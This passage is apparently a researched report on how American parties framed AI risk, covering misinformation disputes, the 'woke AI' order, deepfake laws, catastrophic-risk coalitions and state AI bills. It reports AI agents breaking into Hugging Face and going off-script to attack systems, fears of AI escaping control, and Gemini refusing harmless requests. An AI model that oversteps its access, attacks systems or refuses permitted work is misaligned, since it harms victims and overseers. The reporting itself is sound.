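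| English-language notes, January 2023 to June 2024 | On Republicans' posts | On Democrats' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all 218,382 proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Share of the 19,569 helpful notes | 70% | 30% |

The Republican share rose from 60 to 70 percent when agreement across political lines was required, although this requirement should have reduced any imbalance caused by partisan volunteers. A random sample of posts also indicated that Republicans did not outnumber Democrats on X. The ratio of 2.3 to 1 depends on how the researchers guessed each user's party, and two other methods gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1. Volunteers also choose which posts to check, so the count omits falsehoods that nobody challenges.

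Together, the two studies make unequal sharing the better explanation for most of the unequal enforcement. They don't justify the decision about the laptop, and conservatives can still reasonably worry about who judges the close cases. The studies also suggest that changing the judges won't end the dispute. In January 2025, Meta replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States, whom Mark Zuckerberg called too politically biased, with notes written by users. If Renault and colleagues are right, Republicans will also receive more of those notes than Democrats.

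### How the quarrel reached AI

Chatbots gave the old complaint a new form, because the company itself produces the words and pictures. In February 2024 Google launched a feature that let its Gemini chatbot draw people, and within three weeks users were sharing its pictures of America's founding fathers as people of colour. Google switched the feature off. The senior vice president responsible admitted in a public apology, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive" (Raghavan, 2024). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the responses had "shown bias" and called this "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024).

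According to Raghavan, as reported in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for prompts where a range made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than the company intended, and refused harmless requests. Earlier image generators tended to draw doctors as white men, which the left had complained about, and Google's attempt to correct this produced the images that the right complained about. Conservatives concluded that somebody had deliberately built politics into the product. They were right that engineers had chosen to favour diversity, but evidently nobody at Google had wanted Gemini to depict George Washington as black.

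Republicans in Congress then extended their inquiries from social media to AI. A Senate Commerce Committee paper accused the federal cybersecurity agency of becoming a censor under Biden. The agency had passed reports of false election posts to platforms. The paper also warned that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were turning to AI. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 companies for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure*. The companies included OpenAI, Google's parent company Alphabet and Anthropic, but not Elon Musk's xAI.

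Jordan was also investigating foreign governments, a theme Vance, by then vice president, had taken up in Paris in February 2025. Later that month Jordan subpoenaed X for information on foreign censorship of Americans' speech, and in November he subpoenaed Sam Altman over OpenAI's dealings with regulators in places such as the European Union, Britain and Brazil, whose disinformation rules he thought could limit what Americans may say, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). The following spring, Jordan's office announced letters to ten companies, this time including xAI, and said that companies had already handed over thousands of documents, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). These requests for documents don't show that any official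 made an AI company suppress conservative views.

### What the Trump administration changed

Biden's executive order of October 2023 listed disinformation and bias among the dangers of AI, which made it an easy target for Republicans. The party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. In a separate order that day, he accused the previous government of restricting speech "under the guise of combatting" misinformation. Three days later he replaced Biden's AI order with one that called for systems free from ideological bias.

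The repeal of Biden's order also ended a requirement that companies tell the government about safety tests of their most powerful models. That requirement was aimed at weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control rather than bias or misinformation. Republicans objected to it for other reasons, mainly that it burdened companies.

The Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" next, in June 2025, when it renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for too long. Yet the centre kept much of its work on dangerous capabilities. AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* describes its new mission as standards, national security and competitiveness, and notes that existing laws against discrimination still apply to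 AI.

In July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) remove all mention of misinformation, climate change and diversity policies from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of an AI system. Thirteen months later, the website for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) still displayed the 2023 text, under a notice that a revised version was in progress.

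Removing the word "misinformation" from a voluntary framework does not stop companies from testing their chatbots for falsehoods, and the framework's first requirement of a trustworthy system is that it be "valid and reliable". The word matters more when public funding depends on it. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American research, announced that it would no longer support work on combating misinformation if that work could be used to restrict Americans' speech, and it cancelled grants in the field.

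The same Action Plan still describes malicious deepfakes as a growing threat to individuals, institutions and the courts, where someone might submit fabricated evidence, as the law firm Paul Hastings points out. The administration kept much of the worry about fakes but dropped the word "misinformation," which had come to mean censorship to Republicans.

### The order against "woke AI"

Trump signed the order on the day the plan came out, saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), opens with Gemini's images of the founding fathers, a pope and Vikings. It also cites a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements while making them for other races,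 and another model's statement that a user should not "misgender" somebody even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI".

The rules that follow are narrower than this language suggests. They apply only to language models that federal agencies buy, which must satisfy two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the second requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives its chatbot. If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem,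 the agency can end the contract and charge it for removing the system. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing rules.

The truth-seeking principle is in effect a rule against misinformation. It also makes federal officials judges of what is true, a power Republicans had refused to trust them with in 2022. The cases differ in that a company can decline government business, while an ordinary user had no say when officials pressed Twitter about a post. The government, as a buyer, may also reasonably insist on accuracy. But the order demands neutrality while calling one set of ideas a "dogma", so it takes a side on at least one question.

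Democrats responded with the Republicans' old argument. The day Trump signed the order, Markey (2025), a senator from Massachusetts, wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, urging them to fight it. He said it was unconstitutional for the government to use its contracts to push companies toward particular political views, and he called the claim of bias "factually baseless", citing both social media studies described above.

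His constitutional argument is stronger than his factual one. The studies concern what people post, so they can't show whether chatbots lean left. In a 2025 study, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall found that Americans of both parties saw a left-wing slant in most of the popular models tested. Markey's main example of right-wing bias was a post in which Grok wrote that xAI had "tried to train me to appeal to the right". A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, since it can make up a plausible answer.

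### Two kinds of deepfake law

Rules about content can still win votes from both parties. In 2025, Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, got the Take It Down Act through the Senate without opposition. The House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows.

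California's laws on election deepfakes had a very different reception. Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, signed them in September 2024. AB 2839 let anyone who received a "materially deceptive" fake of a candidate near an election sue the person who distributed it. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove such fakes when users reported them. Christopher Kohls, a conservative who makes satirical videos, sued within minutes of the signing. That July he had published a parody advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Newsom had condemned the video and cited it when he signed AB 2839, although a legislator had introduced the bill in February, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Newsom's spokesman said satire remained "alive and well in California" (Fortune, 2024).

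Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 that October and struck it down in U.S. District Court, E.D. California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that political deepfakes endanger elections and that California had a compelling reason to act. But he found that the law favored one side, because it punished fakes likely to harm a candidate and ignored those likely to help. A fake video of a senator taking a bribe could lead to a lawsuit, while one of her rescuing a child could not. The law also covered parody. The state's lawyers argued that it didn't apply to Kohls's jokes, though they had earlier told the court that a voter might have taken the Harris video for real. Parodists could protect themselves by adding a label, but Mendez thought this would "kill the joke", as Kohls's lawyers recount in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*.

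| | Take It Down Act | California's AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | The person in the image | A candidate, or voters in general |
| Speech at stake | Intimate images | Political speech, including parody |
| Central question for a court | Did the person consent? | Would people take it for real, and is it likely to do harm? |
| Who can start a case | Federal prosecutors | Anyone who received the content |

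The third row probably explains most of the difference. The Take It Down Act covers real photographs as well as fakes, so a judge doesn't have to rule on what is true, only on whether the person agreed. Under AB 2839, a judge would have had to decide in the middle of a campaign whether a video was deceptive and whether it would lose a candidate votes. Twitter had made a similar decision about the laptop.

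The federal act also poses risks to speech. Civil liberties groups warned that platforms with 48 hours to check a complaint will remove lawful images to be safe. Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". He was presumably joking, but a politician could request the removal of an embarrassing picture that is not intimate.

Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive, such as a ban on false statements about when, where or how to vote. He also thought California should have tried methods that don't restrict speech, and cited evidence from the plaintiffs' expert that Community Notes and Grok were already correcting falsehoods at scale. Community Notes flag Republicans more than twice as often as Democrats, and in 2024 Grok gave voters wrong information about ballot deadlines.

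A judge had struck down the platform law, AB 2655, a few weeks earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Musk's company X had joined the challenge, and the court held that a federal law shielding platforms from liability for users' posts overrode the state law. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026.

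Both Republicans and Democrats have passed laws on election deepfakes. Texas passed one of the first in 2019, and Florida began requiring labels on AI-made political advertisements in 2024, both under Republican control. California's law became a partisan issue after the state's Democratic governor cited a conservative's joke as the kind of thing it would stop.

### What each side would count as a fix

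Left and right both say that AI is biased, and at times they have agreed on what that means. In December 2024 a House task force with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats reported that discrimination can arise from an AI system's design, its training data or its users' mistakes. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation usually allied with the left, welcomed the report, particularly what the task force wrote about facial recognition in policing.

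People on the left usually judge bias by results. If mortgage software rejects more black applicants than white ones with similar finances, they call it biased whether or not anyone intended it. They propose more representative data, tests that compare error rates between groups, and a ban on the tool if it keeps failing. People on the right more often object to deliberate steering, which is why Trump's order forbids judgments that developers *intentionally* encode. They want the steering removed, or at least disclosed. To them, a company that adjusts its software until both groups have equal approval rates has introduced bias.

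Image generators illustrate why one AI product can't always satisfy both the left and the right. About a tenth of the chief executives of America's largest companies are women. Suppose an image generator, asked for ten chief executives, draws ten men because its training pictures show mostly men. Both sides could call that inaccurate. Many conservatives would be content if engineers adjusted it to draw nine men and one woman, which matches the facts. Some people on the left would object that girls would learn from the pictures not to expect the job, and would prefer five of each. A conservative could fairly call an even split a political choice, and a progressive could answer that reproducing an existing inequality is also a political choice.

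This conflict disappears when the question has a plain factual answer. Neither the left nor the right benefits when an AI system depicts George Washington as black or a facial recognition tool identifies the wrong woman as a carjacking suspect.

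## How did catastrophic risk find supporters and opponents on both sides?

Catastrophic risk has divided both the left and the right, whereas the dispute over misinformation set Republican leaders against Democratic ones. On 15 September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, the strategist behind Donald Trump's 2016 victory, spoke one after the other at a conference in Washington, and both warned of a possible catastrophe. The day before, Trump had called such warnings a hoax. Some of the left's best-known critics of AI companies also reject the warnings as industry hype.

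### Doubters and believers on the right

The tech right mainly accuses AI companies of regulatory capture, which here means spreading fear to get rules that protect them from competition. Marc Andreessen made this argument in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, a week after the extinction statement. He borrowed an old story about Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his version, the Baptists are people who truly fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open models.

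David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", after one of its co-founders published an essay about his fear of what the company was building. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Sacks has also blamed alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. When the warnings grew louder in September 2026, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming election and competition from open-source AI.

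Regulation can work this way. A compulsory safety audit costing $5 million a year would take half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in sales, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that start-ups were among his most important customers, and that the California safety law his company had supported was aimed at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold largely resolves the complaint about start-ups. It is less help to a large company that gives its models away, which might find the same rules harder to meet than a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

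Trump has made an argument that is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If strict rules would bankrupt the AI companies, the companies can't be seeking those rules to get rich. Even a company that would profit from a warning may be telling the truth. The capture charge also doesn't explain why people with no company to protect give the same warning, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google before he spoke out, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic.

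Bannon shares Sacks's low opinion of the chief executives but thinks the danger is real. Joe Allen has covered transhumanism for years on Bannon's podcast, *War Room*. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that at the September conference Bannon praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk". He then accused the companies of wanting "to socialize all the risk with the American people", including through bailouts, while keeping the profits.

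Josh Hawley's objections are partly moral. In September 2025 he told a conservative conference that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". That month he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced systems for government testing, including for loss of control. A year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a joint AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By then Hawley could cite a real attack, and at a hearing he chaired on 30 September he proposed making companies liable when their AI agents attack someone. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with the White House and much of his party.

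Some religious conservatives had asked Trump for a middle course. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to him supporting AI that cures diseases and solves practical problems, but opposing machines smarter than people that nobody knows how to control. They supported Trump and wanted America to lead in AI, so their letter doesn't fit the tech right's view of safety advocates as a Democratic network.

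### Doubters and believers on the left

Emily Bender's doubts come from linguistics. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller imagined an intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their replies from patterns in their messages. When one of them asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks. If a language model is in the octopus's position, a warning that it might outwit humanity sounds like an advertisement. In their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, Bender and Alex Hanna treat AI's "boosters" and "doomers" as alike, since both tell the public that the machines are immensely powerful.

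Bender and Hanna therefore agree with Sacks that companies benefit from fear, but they think the benefit is sales and investment, and they want more regulation. The events of July 2026 weaken part of their case. After Bender told the BBC that the companies' claims of power were unsubstantiated, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It made no difference to Hugging Face whether the agents understood anything in her sense. But the break-in doesn't refute her view that extinction is an imaginary scenario, and it supports her demand that companies answer for what their products do now.

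Sanders came to the subject through concern about jobs. In October 2025 his Senate staff estimated in a report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. The next month he discussed AI's dangers with Hinton at Georgetown University. By September 2026 he was warning that AI more intelligent than people "will escape human control with potentially catastrophic consequences". He welcomed Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to slow down, but compared the companies to a driver heading for a cliff, who needs to brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

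On 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presents the bill as the work of leading progressives, and the Democratic Party as a whole has been more hesitant. *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026) quotes Democratic strategists frustrated that their leaders had not taken on the technology companies, and reports that congressional Democrats were split between modest rules both parties could accept and much stronger ones.

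| | Could AI escape human control? | Why do AI companies warn about it? | What should happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Sacks | They dismiss the fear | To get rules that keep out rivals | Fast development, light regulation |
| Bannon and Hawley | Yes | Bannon suspects they want the public to bear the losses | Bannon would cut China off first; Hawley would make companies liable |
| Bender and Hanna | They dismiss the fear | To make their products seem powerful | Rules on present harms |
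| Sanders and Casar | Yes | Sanders accepts the warnings but not the voluntary remedy | A ban on superintelligence |

People in all four groups distrust at least some AI companies, so distrust alone doesn't predict whether someone believes the warnings.

### The statement against superintelligence

Bannon's position had been public since 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in", as quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The 2023 extinction statement had only asked governments to make the risk a priority, while this one proposed a specific remedy, which usually reduces the number of people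 willing to sign.

The open letter still drew the broadest group of signatories of any on AI safety, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, and so did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been the highest-ranking US military officer, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI.

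The statement drew broad support partly because of how it was worded. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reports that it lists several concerns, "ranging from human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" to losses of liberty and dignity, national security risks and extinction. A trade unionist could sign because of economic obsolescence and an admiral because of national security, without either accepting the other's reason. Signing also didn't commit anyone to a particular law, regulator or date.

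Bannon's signature reflected "potentially growing AI unease among the populist right", according to The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). Unease did grow among politicians and broadcasters on the right, but YouGov found that ordinary conservatives' fear of extinction barely changed between 2023 and September 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

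In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the military use its model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without a human in control. Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" give these up. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage American systems.

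The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found the label "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She ruled that the government had no credible threat in mind and was retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it publicly during the contract talks (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). In late September, the federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, arguing that the decision would let the government punish any American company for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic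 Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

The two sides disagree about less than the lawsuits suggest. The central point of *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog, is that the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with its operations. Lin accepted that too. Her order lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, but forbids it to tell its contractors that they can't do unrelated business with Anthropic. The remaining dispute is over how far the government may go beyond ending its own purchases.

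Neither of Anthropic's exceptions was about extinction, but the dispute put the company best known for warning of catastrophe into open conflict with a Republican president over limits on surveillance that the left and many libertarians support. The administration was already hostile, since Sacks had attacked Anthropic four months earlier, but the dispute gave Trump a villain. In September he boasted that his government had stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

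### What the administration did after the incidents

The administration became interested in dangerous models before the July break-in. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a sharp change of course. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were deciding in July which companies could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews reposted the CNBC report as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the White House approved releases. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not published the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework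 for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Then AI company leaders asked for restraint. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He cited both AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Trump responded two days later in a series of posts. He called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax, compared it to climate change, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He said only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

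Two weeks later he signed an agreement with the people he had been mocking. The accord of 29 September commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX to "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interpreted the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, be optimistic and police themselves.

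On 3 December the companies and the heads of Trump's AI task force set the first deadlines under the legally non-binding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

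Trump's words and his government's actions conflict less than they seem to. He denies that AI will take over, while his officials treat powerful models as hacking tools that the wrong people could obtain. The officials' concern is misuse, which conservatives have often found easier to accept as a risk than loss of control. Trump's position also makes things awkward for the government's own testers, who may find evidence for something he has called a hoax. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the White House asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre in November to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

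### One break-in, two opposed magazines

The break-in at Hugging Face persuaded people who agree about little else that the threat from AI is serious. *The Left Is Right About AI* (Day, 2026) opens with what Day calls an embarrassing confession that he thinks Ezra Klein is right. Day is a senior editor of The American Conservative, and Klein is a liberal columnist at the New York Times whom Day blames for mainstreaming left-wing excess on sex and race. Day's argument about AI doesn't depend on Klein's other opinions. He argues that power, water and money now depend on connected computer systems, and that agents have proved able to go off-script and attack such systems, so any threat of this kind should be taken seriously. He thinks the danger has moved from "sci-fi-sounding speculation to established fact".

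Day also describes the right as still undecided. He sees a consensus forming among conservatives that "AI doomerism" is "dumb if not dastardly", and says that his magazine's executive director disagrees with him about AI while another senior editor agrees with him. He expects Democrats to preach against AI without solving any of its problems.

In *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (International Viewpoint, 2026), the socialist Dan La Botz starts from the same break-in. He divides the country into those who want to accelerate AI, among them Trump, Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, and those who want to slow or regulate it, among them Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, Bannon, Altman, Amodei and Musk. La Botz favours the second group, which is odd for a socialist because it includes three of the country's most powerful executives. He compares the dispute to the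 1950s debate over nuclear energy and writes that "we have a new movement to build", since the public has not mobilised apart from local protests against data centres.

Other socialists reject such a movement. In *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026), the World Socialist Web Site attacks Sanders and the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten for sharing a platform with Bannon and with Amy Kremer, who organised the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021. It calls this an alliance with "the fascist right". The objection to Sanders concerns his allies and does not depend on whether his claims about AI are true.

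Two essays in small political magazines show that a person can change sides on AI without changing sides on any other issue, but they can't show how many people think this way.

### Four routes to the same conclusion

Distrust of corporate power is the easiest shared motive to find on the left and the right. Sanders complains that "a handful of the richest people in the world" have made nearly all the decisions about AI. Bannon says Americans will no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", as Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. For Sanders the oligarchs are employers and political donors, while many conservatives also remember them as the people who suspended Trump's accounts. Klein calls this distrust among voters "AI populism", the belief that AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". In one poll of contested districts and states that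 Winsor cites, 65 percent agreed that AI executives belong to "a corrupt elite", but the pollsters worded the accusation so strongly that the result may exaggerate how many people hold this view unprompted.

A belief in human dignity can also lead people on the left and right to similar objections to AI. Hawley's attack on transhumanism from the Christian right resembles Émile Torres's attack from the left on the posthuman ambitions of the AI safety camp. Pope Leo XIV, in his first address to the cardinals in May 2025, said AI posed "new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour". A Christian who believes people are made in God's image may object to people trying to make their own replacements, and a secular humanist may agree without sharing that belief.

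Worry about jobs is also connected to the fear of catastrophe, though less obviously. A machine that could do nearly every job would need most of the abilities that concern people who fear losing control of AI. Someone who expects mass unemployment has therefore already accepted that such machines could be built, which is the premise sceptics such as Bender find hardest to believe, and has only to ask who would control them.

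People on both sides of the debate over catastrophic risk cite national security. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that Congress could not impose a moratorium because "we will lose the race" to China. Amodei, whose company sells to governments, worries about losing control of the systems. The central question is whether the country that first builds a superintelligence could control it. Coming second would be dangerous if the winner could control it, but if it couldn't, every country would suffer, including the winner.

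### Can such an alliance agree on a remedy?

The alliance remained united on the ban in the October 2025 statement. The institute that organised the statement followed up in March 2026 with 33 principles, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that companies should be accountable, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). The institute also organised the September conference, where Sanders and Bannon both called for tougher limits on AI.

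Sanders and Bannon disagree about China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, China's president, to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wants to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party, denying the party chips and access to American technology, before turning to rules at home. The disagreement matters because an American ban would not stop a Chinese laboratory, so anyone who supports a ban needs an answer to Johnson's objection.

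Their answers are partly compatible. During the cold war the United States restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons with it. A shortage of chips might give China a reason to sign an agreement to pause. But it might also convince China that America wanted a pause only to stay ahead. Each government would also find it hard to check what the other's data centres were doing.

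Sanders and Bannon also disagree about who should act. Sanders wants legislation, but Bannon thinks that will take too long and would prefer an executive order from Trump, whom Sanders had just called embarrassingly ignorant about AI. The bill that Sanders and Casar announced eight days later makes the disagreement harder to settle, because it would create a new federal department, and Bannon promised in 2017 to work for the "deconstruction of the administrative state".

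Hawley's liability proposal might suit both men better. It would need an act of Congress but no new department, because victims could take the companies to court. It would also punish the executives they both blame. But it is a better remedy for hacking than for extinction, because extinction would leave no one to bring a case.

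## How has the framing shaped American laws and elections?

The way people describe an AI risk seems to have had more influence on which state laws federal officials try to override than on which bills governors sign. Governors have signed laws about both catastrophe and children, and have vetoed stronger bills about both. But federal officials who want to override state laws have promised to spare those that protect children, while attacking a Colorado law on discrimination by name. In the 2026 midterm elections, voters heard more about data centres than any other AI issue, and data centres have little to do with either misinformation or extinction.

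### The same harm with a weaker remedy

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, got a bill called SB 1047 through California's legislature. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and aimed to prevent catastrophes, such as a chemical weapon that killed many people or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued those who broke the rules.

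The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety helped sponsor the bill, and Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the actors' union supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Marc Andreessen's firm opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Since Wiener, Pelosi and Newsom are all Democrats, the dispute did not follow party lines.

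Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It covers the same kind of harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But it requires much less of companies. The largest developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who report dangers. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

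Both bills had the same author, went to the same governor and addressed the same fear, so the choice of harm can't explain why one failed and the other passed. The second bill's weaker remedy is a better explanation, though not the only possible one. Between the two bills, a group of experts whom Newsom had appointed recommended more transparency, which gave him a reason to sign the second.

Two bills about children and chatbots are easier to compare, because Newsom decided both on the same day in October 2025. SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to follow a set procedure when a user talks about suicide, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. It also lets people sue if a violation injures them. Megan Garcia, whose fourteen-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, campaigned for SB 243. AB 1064 would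 have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging things like self-harm. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, preferred AB 1064 and had withdrawn its support for SB 243 after amendments weakened it. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, which he thought might amount to a ban on children using such products.

Something similar happened to a single bill in New York, the RAISE Act, which also concerns catastrophes. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, are both Democrats. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 that allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed the bill that December only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

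| Bill | Harm | Main remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Duty of care, audits, ability to shut a model down | Vetoed, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Published safety plans, incident reports | Signed, 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed with changes, 2025 |
| California AB 1064 | Harm to children | No companion chatbots for children unless safe | Vetoed, 2025 |
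| California SB 243 | Harm to children | Suicide procedures, reminders, right to sue | Signed, 2025 |
| Colorado AI Act | Discrimination | Duty of care in decisions such as hiring and lending | Signed, 2024; replaced, 2026 |

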